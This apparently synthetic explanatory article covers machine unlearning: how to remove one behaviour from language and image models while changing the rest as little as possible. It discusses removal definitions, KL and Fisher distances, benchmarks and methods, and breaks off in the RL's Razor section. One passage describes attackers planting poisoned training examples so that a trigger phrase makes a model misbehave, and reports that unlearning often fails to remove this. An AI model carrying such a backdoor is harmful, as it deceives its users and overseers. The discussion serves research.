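# Removing one behaviour from a generative model while changing the rest as little as possible

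## Generative models and the problem of removing one behaviour

A generative model is a program that produces new text, images or other data resembling its training examples. Mathematically, it is a probability distribution that assigns a probability to every possible output, such as a sentence or picture. Running the model draws one output at random according to these probabilities. There are too many possible outputs to list each one's probability, so the model's parameters, which are millions or billions of adjustable numbers, determine the probabilities instead. Training adjusts the parameters until outputs like the training examples become likely.

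Models trained this way learn things their makers never wanted them to. A text model may recite somebody's home address, and an image model may draw a particular real person on request. Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it no longer shows the effect of certain data, knowledge or concepts. The original model is the model before this change, and the unwanted behaviour is the one kind of output, piece of knowledge or habit to be removed. Unlearning is difficult because the parameters that produce the unwanted behaviour also produce much of what the model does well, so a careless change causes collateral damage to those abilities.

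### How the models work

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The program draws one token, appends it to the text and repeats. The probability of a whole answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is therefore a product, one factor per token:

$$\pi(y\mid x)=\pi(y_1\mid x)\,\pi(y_2\mid x,y_1)\,\pi(y_3\mid x,y_1,y_2)\cdots$$

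Memorisation raises these factors. If a model has learned nothing about a particular ten-digit phone number, with one token per digit, it gives each correct digit a probability of about 0.1 and produces the full number about once in ten billion tries. If training has raised each factor to 0.9, the model produces the full number about 35% of the time.

Training adjusts a model's parameters to raise the probability it gives to the token that actually comes next in a real text. It does this by lowering the loss, which is minus the logarithm of that probability. The loss is zero when the model gives the correct token a probability of one, and it grows without limit as the probability falls towards zero. An obvious way to attempt unlearning is to raise the loss on the unwanted examples instead, but Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) found in *Negative Preference Optimization* that this often quickly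 destroys nearly all of a model's abilities, which they call catastrophic collapse.

Many image generators are diffusion models, which turn random noise into a picture. Khalafi, Ribeiro and Ding (2026), in *Unlearning in Diffusion Models*, describe them as a pair of processes. The forward process takes a real image $x_0$ and spoils it gradually, at each step $t$ shrinking the image slightly and mixing in fresh Gaussian noise $w_t$:

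$$x_t=\sqrt{1-\beta_t}\,x_{t-1}+\sqrt{\beta_t}\,w_t$$

The number $\beta_t$, between 0 and 1, sets how much noise is added at step $t$. After enough steps, nothing of the original image is left. The backward process removes the noise, using a neural network to estimate the noise in a noisy image. Up to a scaling factor, this is the same as estimating the score, the direction in which a small change would make the noisy image more probable. To generate an image, the program starts from pure noise, then repeatedly removes a little of the estimated noise and adds a smaller amount of new noise. When the score estimate is accurate, the generated images follow the distribution of the training data.

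A text prompt steers the process. A separate network turns the prompt into a list of numbers, and the denoising network, trained on captioned pictures, takes that list as an extra input at every step. The same starting noise then becomes a horse under one prompt and a harbour under another, so an image model, like a language model, has a different distribution of outputs for each prompt. But a diffusion model doesn't directly give the probability of a particular picture, which makes changes in the model harder to measure.

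Both kinds of model can undergo fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Most practical unlearning is fine-tuning with an unusual objective. It uses a forget set, which holds examples of what should be removed, and a retain set, which holds examples of what the model should keep doing. Zhang and colleagues base their definition on the simplest case, where the retain set is all the training data outside the forget set. A model trained from scratch on that retain set alone (the retrained model) often serves as the standard of comparison. For a large commercial model, the retain set is in practice a small sample of the model's many uses, so good results on it are only partial evidence that the rest of the model's behaviour has been preserved.

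A model's utility is how well it does everything other than the unwanted behaviour. Zhang and colleagues show why utility needs its own measurement with the extreme case of a model that answers "I don't know" to every question. Such a model has, in a sense, forgotten the forget set very well, but it is useless.

### Why anyone wants a behaviour removed

The oldest motive for removing a behaviour is privacy. Language models can reproduce personal details from their training text, including social security numbers. *Article 17 Right to erasure (‘right to be forgotten’)* of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people have an organisation erase their personal data. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, counts this among the most frequently exercised rights in the regulation. *The right to erasure (Articles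 17 & 19 of the GDPR)*, by Ireland's Data Protection Commission, lists exceptions that include freedom of expression, legal obligations and scientific research.

It is less clear how a rule written with databases in mind applies to a trained model. Graßhoff, Hansen and colleagues (2026) report in *Models in the dark* that, according to the EDPB, personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters even when nobody designed the model to produce it. If it does, deleting the row from the training data is not enough. Graßhoff and colleagues add that the training data is a poor guide to what a model holds, because models fail to memorise much of what they train on and sometimes infer or invent facts about people that were in no document.

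Copyright raises a similar problem, since a text model can reproduce passages from memorised novels (the *Harry Potter* books are the usual example) and an image model can reproduce protected pictures. Hazardous knowledge differs because nobody's rights in the data are at stake. Zhang and colleagues describe the risk that an assistant for biologists could also help somebody overcome the bottlenecks in making a biological weapon. That knowledge is closely related to ordinary, useful biology and may not come from any particular document.

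The newest legal pressure concerns sexual images of real people. Since 2 December 2026, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that generate sexually explicit or intimate content without the depicted person's consent, including "nudification" apps, and systems that generate child sexual abuse material. The European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply* gives the maximum fine as €35 million or, for a company, up to 7% of worldwide annual turnover. The amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), also applies the ban to a general image generator if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider lacks adequate safeguards against them.

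Nudes that depict no identifiable person remain lawful under the same regulation, as do intimate images to which the person depicted has explicitly consented. A provider who responds to the regulation by making a model unable to draw the human body removes much more than the law requires.

Not all of these laws require changing the model itself. The regulation on intimate images accepts safeguards such as filtering prompts and outputs, cleaning the training data, and training the model to refuse. A filter is a much weaker answer to the right to erasure because, as Graßhoff and colleagues point out, the data stays in the model and people have repeatedly found ways round such filters. If a developer publishes a model's parameters, anyone who downloads them can also run the model without any filter.

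Researchers mostly test unlearning in language models on three public benchmarks, which match these motives fairly well. TOFU consists of biographies of 200 fictitious authors, and a model that has learned all 200 must then forget 1%, 5% or 10% of them. MUSE uses news articles and the *Harry Potter* books, and scores the changed model on six criteria, including verbatim recitation, leakage of private information and remaining utility. WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) uses multiple-choice questions to measure hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity.

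### Why developers do not simply retrain

If some of the training data caused the problem, the clean solution is to remove it and retrain the model. *Effective implementation of data subjects’ rights* (Shrishak, 2025), an expert report commissioned by the EDPB, calls this an effective way to implement erasure and says it works well for small models. Retraining a large model is very expensive, and every new batch of requests means doing it again. Speed also matters, and *Machine Unlearning* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, lists finishing within the time the law allows among the requirements for any method. Retraining also assumes that the developer still has the training data, but a company that has adapted somebody else's model usually never had it.

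Lawyers disagree about whether a person can insist on full retraining despite its cost, and Graßhoff and colleagues describe the two positions. Some legal scholars argue that full retraining is the only method with a proven guarantee, so a request for it has a basis in Article 17. The French data protection authority, CNIL, holds that the very high cost can justify refusing the request. While this remains unsettled, people mostly rely on cheaper methods in practice.

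A developer can limit retraining by dividing the training data into portions, called shards, and training a separate component on each. On a deletion request, the developer retrains only the component whose shard held the data. Shrishak describes this as the best-known approach to exact removal. It has to be in place before training starts, so it can't be used on models that already exist. It also suits single records better than concepts, since pictures of a famous person, for example, would turn up in many shards.

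Shrishak also explains why editing the finished parameters directly is hard. Nobody can say precisely how one training example affected the parameters of a deep network. Training is also incremental, so an early example influences every later update. The remaining option is approximate unlearning, which adjusts the finished model until the behaviour is gone, without guaranteeing that the rest is preserved. Graßhoff and colleagues report that models after unlearning typically perform worse than retrained ones, with losses that can grow steeply as more data is removed. They note that a company has little incentive to honour a request that would ruin its product, and that the AI Act separately requires providers of high-risk systems to keep them accurate. Removal is therefore workable only if it also preserves the model's utility.

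### A model with three outputs

Suppose a model produces only three kinds of output, A, B and C, with probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, and A is unwanted. Since probabilities add up to 1, any probability removed from A has to go to B or C. For example, moving half of A's probability to B gives a changed model with probabilities 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3.

To say how far this is from the original, researchers commonly use the KL divergence (Kullback–Leibler divergence). For each output it takes the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' probabilities, and then averages these logarithms. With $p$ for the changed model and $q$ for the original:

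$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_x p(x)\,\ln\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

The result is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms its unit is the nat. It is not a distance in the everyday sense, because swapping $p$ and $q$ changes the answer. The version above averages over the changed model's outputs and goes by the name of reverse KL. Forward KL, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p)$, averages over the original model's outputs. For the example:

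$$\text{reverse: } 0.1\ln\tfrac{0.1}{0.2}+0.6\ln\tfrac{0.6}{0.5}+0.3\ln\tfrac{0.3}{0.3}\approx-0.069+0.109+0=0.040$$

$$\text{forward: } 0.2\ln\tfrac{0.2}{0.1}+0.5\ln\tfrac{0.5}{0.6}+0.3\ln\tfrac{0.3}{0.3}\approx0.139-0.091+0\approx0.047$$

The positive term in the reverse sum comes from the probability B gained, and in the forward sum from the probability A lost. The two KL values are close here, but if the changed model never produces A, forward KL is infinite while reverse KL stays finite.

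Another changed model has probabilities 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8. It produces A exactly as often as the previous one, so a test that measures only A gives the same result for both. But the probability of B has fallen from 0.5 in the original to 0.1. The reverse KL from the original is about 0.55 nats and the forward KL about 0.65, each more than ten times the figure for the previous model. There are infinitely many other ways to reduce A to 0.1, and some stay closer to the original than 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3 does.

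A real model differs from this one mainly in scale. It has a separate distribution for each prompt and far too many outputs to list, so developers have to estimate the divergence from samples. They face the same choice, which Khalafi and colleagues pose as an optimisation problem of minimising the deviation from the original model, subject to explicit constraints that keep the result away from the unwanted behaviour.

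## What counts as removing a behaviour

A developer who wants to remove a behaviour while changing the rest of the model as little as possible first has to define exactly what counts as removal. This definition is the removal condition. Researchers use at least four removal conditions, and a model can meet one while failing another.

### Four versions of the removal condition

Take a language model that can recite a well-known novel, and suppose its developer has to put an end to that. The removal condition could be any of these:

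- The model never outputs a passage from the novel.
- The model outputs such passages less often than some threshold, say once in a million attempts to extract one.
- The model matches one retrained without the novel.
- The model lacks the knowledge in the novel, so it can't answer questions about the characters or the plot.

A language model normally gives every token a probability above zero, so it has some tiny chance of producing any possible text, including any page of the novel. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) point out in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that a model can likewise produce a phone number that was never in its training data. Ensuring that a text never appears therefore requires something outside the model, such as a filter. A realistic requirement for the model itself is to keep the text's probability below a threshold.

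Whether a model meets a threshold for removal depends on which prompts the tester tries. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, report that simple changes, such as paraphrasing a question or asking it in another language, often recover content that a model seemed to have lost. A model can also pass by becoming useless. One model in *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) just repeated words such as "always".

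A model can still state a fact after unlearning has made one particular answer unlikely. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* gives the example of a question about which language the author Hsiao Yun-Hwa usually writes in. Unlearning cut the probability of the reference answer from 0.98 to 0.06, but the new response still contained the key word, "English". Similarly, a model that no longer reproduces any sentence of a novel may still summarise every chapter.

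Whether that is a failure depends on why the developer is removing the novel. US copyright law protects an author's expression but not facts or ideas, as Bogen and colleagues explain, so a copyright owner has a much stronger complaint about recitation than about a correct answer on the plot. But if the developer is removing hazardous knowledge, a weapon recipe in new words is as bad as the original. Benchmarks differ on this too. Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2025) point out that MUSE tests for removal of both the text and the knowledge in it, while CoTAEval tests for removal of only the verbatim text and treats the knowledge as something to keep. A model that can discuss the novel but not recite it therefore does well on CoTAEval and badly on MUSE.

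A developer who does want the knowledge gone has to decide which related facts count as part of it. Yoon and colleagues ask whether a model that must forget that Paris is the capital of France should also stop saying that the Eiffel Tower is in the French capital. Whether the knowledge seems to be gone also depends on the test format, because a model that picks the wrong multiple-choice option may still be able to explain the right one. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) compared 12 unlearning methods on hazardous knowledge and found that models with equal multiple-choice scores could differ a lot when they had to answer in their own words.

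### What it means to match a retrained model

Retraining can produce many different models, because the starting parameters and the order of the examples are random. Even when both are fixed, rounding in the hardware can lead to different parameters, as Thudi, Deza and colleagues note in *Unrolling SGD* (2021). So the standard has to compare the distribution of models that retraining could produce with the distribution that the unlearning method could produce. Unlearning is exact if the two distributions are the same. Thudi and colleagues distinguish two senses of "the same", one about the models' parameters and a weaker one about their outputs.

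Approximate versions allow a small gap. The usual definition has two tolerances, $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, and requires for every set $R$ of possible models that

$$\Pr[\text{retrained}\in R]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[\text{unlearned}\in R]+\delta$$

and that the same holds with the two models swapped. For example, let $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\delta=0$, and suppose that 10% of retrained models would complete a certain sentence from the novel. Then between about 9% and 11% of unlearned models must complete it too. A method that brought this down to zero would fail.

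A model retrained without the novel has still trained on reviews, fan sites and encyclopaedia articles, so it can answer many questions about the novel and quote its famous lines. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, stress that matching the retrained model removes only the extra knowledge that came from training on the forget set. They propose calling this "untraining", and would keep "unlearning" for matching a model that never trained on any example of the concept, whether or not the example is in the forget set. For the novel, this would mean a model that had never trained on the fan sites either.

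Triantafillou and colleagues cite experiments on corrupted training data in which methods built to cancel the effects of a known list of bad examples failed badly when the list was incomplete. But anyone trying to complete the list has to decide where to stop. In Bogen and colleagues' Spider-Man example, deleting the copyrighted pictures leaves photographs of people in Spider-Man costumes, while deleting everything to do with comic books, spiders, and the colours red and blue would remove far more than anyone wanted.

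### "As if never trained on it" or "closest to the original without it"

There are two standards for the finished model. Under the retrained-model standard, it should be as if it had never trained on the forget set. Under the closest-model standard, it should be the model closest to the original whose behaviour meets a removal condition.

The legal case for the retrained-model standard is that it is the most literal reading of erasure. Bogen and colleagues argue that if a law required removing a piece of data from a model's training, suppressing outputs alone would probably not be enough. It is unsettled whether Article 17 of the GDPR requires this. Another advantage of the standard is that a forget set is a definite list of files. Yoon and colleagues contrast this with requests such as "forget harmful behaviour", where someone has to choose a policy before anyone can measure success.

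Another argument, fairness to the data's owner, divides the two standards most sharply. Yoon and colleagues imagine a company that trains its model, without permission, on worked mathematical solutions generated by another firm's model. As an illustration with invented numbers, this might raise the model's score on new problems from 60% to 75%. If the company then trains the model to stop reproducing those solutions, the model keeps the 15-point gain. A model retrained without the solutions would score 60%. Yoon and colleagues hold that the company must remove the skill as well as the text, to the extent that the retrained model would lack it.

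The argument for the closest-model standard is that a developer has the original model and can measure how far a changed model has moved from it. The retrained model usually doesn't exist, and Thudi and colleagues point out that a developer who had it could simply use it instead of measuring the distance to it. Sometimes it isn't even clear what the retrained model would be. Triantafillou and colleagues give the example of edge detection, which image models may learn from many different pictures, so there is no natural subset of the data to leave out.

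The need to keep the model useful supports the same conclusion. Li and colleagues' requirements for a good method include producing a model that behaves as if it had never seen the forgotten data and keeping performance on the remaining data consistent with what it was before. These requirements conflict whenever the forget set taught the model something useful. In the mathematics example, users who had no part in the dispute would get a worse model.

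A retrained model may still do the unwanted thing. Bogen and colleagues give the example of CommonCanvas, an image model that can draw Mickey Mouse even though its training data contained no unlicensed copyrighted pictures of him, only personal photographs in which he happens to appear. They also describe how a model retrained without one person's records could reveal that person's health status by combining what it learned from similar people with details in the prompt. Yoon and colleagues accept that retrained models do such things, but reply that preventing an output is a different goal and should have a different name. This is a reasonable definition, but it implies that someone who needs to prevent an output should not ask for a retrained model.

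How far the standards diverge depends on what the forget set contributed to the original model. Triantafillou and colleagues separate an example's influence on the model's answer to that same example from its influence on other answers, and this gives three cases:

- If the model would have got the forgotten examples right anyway, retraining changes almost nothing. A famous line from the novel that thousands of web pages quote is like this. The closest-model standard does require a change if the removal condition forbids the line.
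- If the model memorised the examples and they affected nothing else, the standards agree. A stray phone number is the obvious candidate: both standards remove the number and leave the rest alone.
- If the examples also shaped other answers, a retrained model loses whatever they taught. The closest model keeps all of it that the removal condition doesn't forbid.

Keeping what the model learned from the forget set can be harmful. An attacker can plant poisoned examples in the training data so that a trigger phrase later makes the model misbehave. If the removal condition covers only those examples, the model closest to the original that meets the condition will still respond to the trigger. Yoon and colleagues cite tests in which existing unlearning methods often failed to remove such effects. Retraining without the poisoned examples would remove them, even if nobody knew the trigger.

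The closest-model standard is only as good as its removal condition. It works well for a developer who objects to something the model does and can describe it, but much less well for a data owner who objects to the use of their data. This is especially true because what a model learned can disappear from its outputs and return after a little further training.

### Why a perfect fit to the retained data proves little

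Somebody who prefers the retrained-model standard still needs a way to recognise success without retraining. *Machine Unlearning under Overparameterization* (Block, Mokhtari and Shakkottai, 2025) shows that low loss on the retain set is not a sufficient test for large models, even though retraining would achieve it. An overparameterised model has enough parameters to fit all its training data perfectly, and many different parameter settings do so. The original model uses one of these settings, so it already has the lowest possible loss on the retain set before any unlearning.

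A model with two parameters and output $\theta_1x_1+\theta_2x_2$ illustrates this. The retain set has one example, with input $(1,0)$ and correct output 1, and the forget set has one, with input $(0,1)$ and correct output 2. Training on both gives $\theta=(1,2)$. The retain loss is then zero, but it would still be zero if $\theta_2$ were 0, 7 or any other value, so $\theta_2=2$ comes entirely from the forget set.

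Block and colleagues therefore ask for the simplest of all the models that fit the retained data best. With $R$ as a measure of complexity and $\mathcal J$ as the loss on the retain set $D_r$, the target is

$$\min_\theta R(\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \theta\in\arg\min_{\theta'}\mathcal J(\theta';D_r)$$

If $R$ is the size of the parameters (the square root of the sum of their squares), the answer in the example is $(1,0)$, which removes the 2 completely. Ordinary training on the retain set alone, starting from zero, gives the same answer because that data never changes $\theta_2$. The closest-model standard gives a different answer. If removal requires the output for the forgotten input to be wrong by at least 0.5, then $(1,1.5)$ meets the condition with a quarter of the movement, but the 1.5 still reveals a good deal about the forgotten 2.

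The same perfect fit disables many common methods. They move the parameters along the gradient of the loss, which is the direction in which the loss changes fastest, and at a perfect fit that gradient is zero on both sets. Block and colleagues prove that such an update does nothing except add whatever random noise the method includes. Their own method, MinNorm-OG, uses the gradient of the model's output instead, which generally isn't zero. It repeats two steps:

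1. Find the change $\Delta$ that makes $\|\theta+\Delta\|^2+\lambda\|\Delta\|^2$ smallest, using only directions that leave the outputs on a sample of retained examples unchanged to a first approximation.
2. Take an ordinary training step on the retain set, to repair the errors that this approximation caused.

The $\lambda$ term keeps each change small because the approximation holds only near the current parameters. In the two-parameter example with $\lambda=1$, each round halves $\theta_2$, from 2 to 1 to 0.5 and so on, and leaves $\theta_1$ unchanged. Because the term limits only the change in each round, the final model can end up far from the original.

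Block and colleagues trained a small network on points from a sine curve plus some poisoned points at a constant height of 1.5, then tried to remove the poison's effect. After 1,000 passes over the data, the largest gap between the network's output and the true curve was 0.84 for MinNorm-OG (the median of 20 runs), 1.29 for the next best method and about 1,700 for gradient ascent, which raises the loss on the forget set. Even 0.84 is a large error, because a sine curve only runs from −1 to 1.

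In another experiment, the forget set had taught the model a useful skill. The pictures were coloured handwritten 0s and 1s. In the retain set the colour always matched the digit, but the forget set held digits in the wrong colour, so the original model had to learn their shapes. The target was a model trained on the retain set alone, which would go by colour and ignore shape. With 1% of the retain set and five passes, MinNorm-OG matched the colour labels on every picture in the median run, against 90% for the best competitor. Two competitors caught up by the tenth pass. Under the closest-model standard, success here would count as damage, because the model has lost the ability to tell digits apart by shape.

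The proofs cover linear models and two-layer networks, and these experiments used small networks and simple pictures. How well the method works on a large language model is an open question.

### Facts that appear in both sets

Real documents often overlap in content. For example, a newspaper may demand the removal of its report on an earthquake that Wikipedia also describes. Jeung and colleagues built a benchmark called DUSK to study this problem. They invented 120 professors, with 20 facts about each, and wrote five documents in different styles, such as an interview and a career timeline. Sixty of the professors appear in all five documents, and each document also includes 12 who appear in no other. One document is the forget set and the other four are the retain set.

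The changed model should lose the wording of the forgotten document and the facts about the 12 professors who appear only in it, and keep everything else. Jeung and colleagues trained one copy of Llama-3-8B, an open language model, on all five documents, and a second copy on the four retained ones as the retrained model. They then applied nine unlearning methods to the first copy. The scores below, out of 100, measure how much the answers overlap with the correct ones for the two reference models and five of the methods.

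| Model | Facts only in the forgotten document | Facts in all five documents | Facts only in the retained documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.8 | 98.6 | 88.7 |
| Retrained | 5.2 | 98.3 | 84.8 |
| Gradient ascent | 24.3 | 50.7 | 52.5 |
| NPO | 43.0 | 73.4 | 69.6 |
| RMU | 55.1 | 74.0 | 64.0 |
| Task vector | 35.3 | 62.4 | 69.1 |
| TAU | 27.5 | 33.5 | 50.7 |

NPO is the negative preference optimisation of Zhang and colleagues. RMU scrambles the model's internal representation of the forgotten text. The task-vector method fine-tunes the model on the forget set, then subtracts the resulting change from the model's parameters. TAU first runs gradient ascent on the most memorised passages, then applies the task-vector method.

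The retrained model lost nearly all the facts unique to the forgotten document and kept the shared ones, which shows that the two kinds of fact can be cleanly separated. It also stayed within four points of the original model on everything it was supposed to keep, so the two standards largely agree here. All nine methods fell well short of both. Most stopped the model from reciting the forgotten document, but it still answered questions about the 12 professors. Scores on the shared facts dropped badly, to between 33.5 and 74.0.

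Jeung and colleagues stopped each method after the first pass in which the score for facts unique to the retained documents fell below 70, so every method was certain to show some damage in that column. Stopping earlier would have done less damage but left more of the facts meant to be forgotten. The stopping rule doesn't explain why the shared facts usually lost more of their score than the facts found only in the retained documents. That is probably because the methods train the model against everything in the forgotten document, including what the other four documents also contain.

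Removing too much is also an error under the retrained-model standard. Jeung and colleagues tested how well each model's probabilities separate the forgotten document from text that no model had seen. The forgotten document scored as partly familiar for a retrained model, because the rest of its training data covered the shared professors. It scored as less familiar for most of the unlearned models. Tests of general ability barely showed this difference. On six standard tests of reasoning, knowledge and bias, the nine unlearning methods averaged between 35.8 and 40.3, against 40.6 for the retrained model.

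## What counts as staying close to the original model

Choosing the closest model that meets a removal condition also requires a definition of "close". The deviation of a changed model is its distance from the original under a stated measure. A developer can compare the two models' outputs or their parameters (also called weights), and the two comparisons often give conflicting results.

### Comparing outputs

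For language models, the usual measure is KL divergence, averaged over a set of prompts. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) explains how to estimate reverse KL from samples. The changed model generates an answer, and each model's log-probabilities for its tokens are summed. The changed model's total minus the original's, averaged over many answers, estimates the reverse KL. For forward KL, the original model generates the answers, and the changed model's total is subtracted from the original's.

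Forward KL is better at detecting lost abilities, and reverse KL at detecting new habits. Suppose the original model gives two answers equally often and a third, offensive one about once in a million tries. If the changed model gives the offensive answer 10% of the time, reverse KL is about 1.06 nats but forward KL only 0.11. If instead the probability of one of the two normal answers falls from a half to one in a million, forward KL is about 6.2 nats and reverse KL only 0.69.

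Both depend on which prompts are used. If a change ruins a model's Welsh, giving a KL of 5 nats on Welsh prompts, but only one prompt in a thousand is in Welsh, the average rises by only 0.005 nats. KL also doesn't measure differences in meaning. A model that switches from British to American spelling can have a large KL from the original without being any less useful.

When the prompts do cover an ability, a small KL guarantees that little of it has gone. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, prove that a model's average score on an old task changes by at most

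$$B\sqrt{\tfrac{H}{2}\,\bar D}$$

Here $B$ is the gap between the best and worst possible scores, $H$ is the maximum length of an answer in tokens, and $\bar D$ is the forward KL per token on the old task's prompts. With scores from 0 to 1, answers of up to 100 tokens and a KL of 0.0002 per token, the average score can change by at most 0.1. At 0.02 per token the limit is 1, the full range of scores, so the bound is only informative for very small changes.

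### Comparing weights

The simplest distance between weights is the straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of squared changes:

$$\|\theta-\theta^*\|=\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i(\theta_i-\theta_i^*)^2}$$

where $\theta^*$ holds the original weights and $\theta$ the changed ones. It needs no prompts and is cheap to compute. Thudi and colleagues use it to compare an unlearned model with a retrained one, and show that a small distance between weights also limits several other measures of the gap between them. Weight distance may also help predict whether removed behaviour will return after further training, but that is a separate question from how much the outputs have changed.

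Two extreme cases show how badly the distance between weights can measure a change in behaviour. In the first, a network has two hidden units, which compute intermediate values. For an input $x$, these values are $\max(0,x)$ and $\max(0,3x)$, and the output is twice the first minus the second. The four weights are 1, 3, 2 and −1. Swapping the hidden units, along with their connections, changes the weights to 3, 1, −1 and 2. The weights have moved by $\sqrt{26}\approx5.1$, but the output is the same for every input. In a real network, the units in a layer of 1,000 can be reordered in 1,000! ways without changing the output.

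The other case is a very sensitive weight. Suppose a model answers every question yes or no, and the log-odds of "yes" are 1,000 times a single weight $w$. The model says yes 88% of the time at $w=0.002$ and 12% of the time at $w=-0.002$, so changing the weight by 0.004 reverses its usual answer to every question.

### Weighting by Fisher information

Fisher information measures how sensitive a model's output probabilities are to each weight. For weight $i$ it is the average squared slope of the log-probability:

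$$F_i=\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{\partial\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\partial\theta_i}\right)^2\right]_{\theta=\theta^*}$$

where the average is over prompts and over the original model's own answers. Multiplying each squared change by its $F_i$ gives a weight distance that counts movement in sensitive weights more heavily.

The reason for this particular weighting comes from KL divergence, as Luo and colleagues explain. KL is at its lowest point, zero, when the two models' weights are equal, so its slope there is zero too. The first thing that matters for a small movement is therefore the curvature, and the curvature of KL at that point is exactly the Fisher information:

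$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\approx\tfrac12(\theta-\theta^*)^{\top}F\,(\theta-\theta^*)\approx\tfrac12\sum_iF_i(\theta_i-\theta_i^*)^2$$

The middle expression uses a full matrix $F$, which also records how pairs of weights interact. For a model with a billion weights, $F$ would have $10^{18}$ entries, so in practice people keep only the diagonal, which has one number per weight. Without the interactions, if one weight goes up and another goes down so that their effects cancel, the diagonal version still counts both changes.

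The table shows each measure for the two extreme cases. For the swapped units, the network's output is the mean of a normal distribution with variance 1, and the input is $x=1$.

| Measure | Hidden units swapped | Sensitive weight moved |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 0 | 1.52 |
| Straight-line distance | 5.1 | 0.004 |
| Half the Fisher-weighted squared distance | 55 | 0.84 |

Fisher weighting detects the sensitive weight, although it underestimates the KL by almost half. It fails completely on the swap because the approximation holds only near the original weights, and the swapped network's weights are far from them.

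### Comparing pictures from the same seed

An image model starts from noise, which the program generates from a number called the seed. With the same prompt, seed and settings, the model makes the same picture each time. A developer can therefore generate a picture before and after changing the model and compare the two pixel by pixel or with a network trained to judge similarity.

Comparing pictures made from the same seeds passes both tests, because swapping hidden units leaves every picture the same, while a damaging change to a sensitive weight visibly changes them. If these pictures barely change, the model's overall distribution of pictures can't have changed much either. But the picture from each seed can change while the distribution stays the same. For example, if a model's "picture" is a single number drawn from a bell curve centred on zero, flipping its sign changes the result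 for each seed but leaves the distribution exactly the same, so the KL between the original and changed models is zero. Similarly, a change that makes horses face left instead of right may not matter to users.

The usual alternative is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares summary statistics of two large sets of pictures. A lower FID means the sets are more alike. It ignores harmless differences between individual pictures, but can also miss that one prompt now gives the wrong subject.

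### Selective Amnesia

Heng and Soh (2023), in *Selective Amnesia*, used Fisher-weighted distance for concept erasure, which is unlearning in an image model whose target is a subject, style or kind of content. They adapted Elastic Weight Consolidation, a method for teaching a network a new task without losing an old one, which slows down changes to the weights that matter most for the old task. In Selective Amnesia the "new task" is to draw something else when asked for the unwanted concept. Training maximises

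$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\big[\log p_\theta(x\mid c_f)\big]-\lambda\sum_i\frac{F_i}{2}(\theta_i-\theta_i^*)^2+\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\big[\log p_\theta(x\mid c_r)\big]$$

Here $c_f$ is a prompt for the unwanted concept and $c_r$ is a prompt for something to keep. The first term trains the model to generate pictures from a substitute distribution $q$ when given $c_f$. The middle term is the Fisher-weighted penalty, and $\lambda$ sets its strength. The last term, called replay, trains the model on pictures the original model generated for $c_r$. The method also computes the Fisher information from the model's own pictures, so it needs none of the training data.

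Heng and Soh use the substitute because, for these models, they can compute only a lower bound on the log-probability. Their derivation starts by lowering the probability of the unwanted pictures, but lowering the bound doesn't necessarily lower the log-probability itself. When they tried lowering the bound on a small model of handwritten digits, the model still drew zeros and its other digits got worse. Raising the probability of different pictures avoids the problem.

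They then removed aeroplanes from a diffusion model trained on CIFAR10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, using random pixels as the substitute. A separate classifier estimated how likely the pictures generated for "airplane" were to show an aeroplane.

| Setting | FID of the other nine classes | Probability of an aeroplane |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 9.67 | 97.9% |
| $\lambda=1$ | 19.3 | 70.0% |
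| $\lambda=10$ | 9.08 | 15.6% |
| $\lambda=100$ | 8.33 | 23.5% |
| $\lambda=10$, no replay | 126 | 73.7% |

A weak Fisher penalty roughly doubled the FID, so the penalty helps. But leaving out replay did far more damage, even with the penalty at a strength that otherwise worked well, so a Fisher-weighted distance was not enough by itself to keep this model's behaviour close to the original. The slight improvement in FID at $\lambda=10$ overstates the gain, because the pictures became less varied.

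Heng and Soh used their method, Selective Amnesia, to erase Brad Pitt from the text-to-image model Stable Diffusion. Their anchor concept, the harmless concept a model learns to draw in place of the erased one, was "a middle aged man". Across 1,000 pictures from 50 prompts, a celebrity detector's average probability for Pitt fell from 0.61 to 0.08. A rival method, ESD, reached 0.02, but 35% of its pictures contained no face, compared with 6% for Selective Amnesia. Selective Amnesia also slightly changed other celebrities with similar features. It worked less well on nudity, which many prompts bring up only indirectly, for example by naming an artist.

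Fisher weighting is still used, mostly as a low-compute substitute for KL when data from old tasks is unavailable. Its main drawback is that estimating $F_i$ takes a lot of compute, especially for diffusion models, because each sample needs a calculation at many noise levels. Luo and colleagues avoid this by treating the distance each weight moved while the model learned earlier tasks as a rough guide to its Fisher information. They protect the weights that moved most and penalise the absolute size of any further movement.

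Luo and colleagues tested this on a model that learned five visual reasoning tasks in a row. Its final average accuracy was 67.3%, against 55.9% for the best competing method. Protecting randomly chosen weights gave only 56.2%, so the choice of weights mattered. Penalising squared movements, as Fisher-weighted distance does, gave 57.4%. They explain that a squared penalty lets many protected weights drift a little, and the drifts add up.

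### RL's Razor

*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) tested which of these measures best predicts how much a model loses, while comparing two ways of fine-tuning. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate fixed example answers. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own answers, and training makes high-reward answers more likely.
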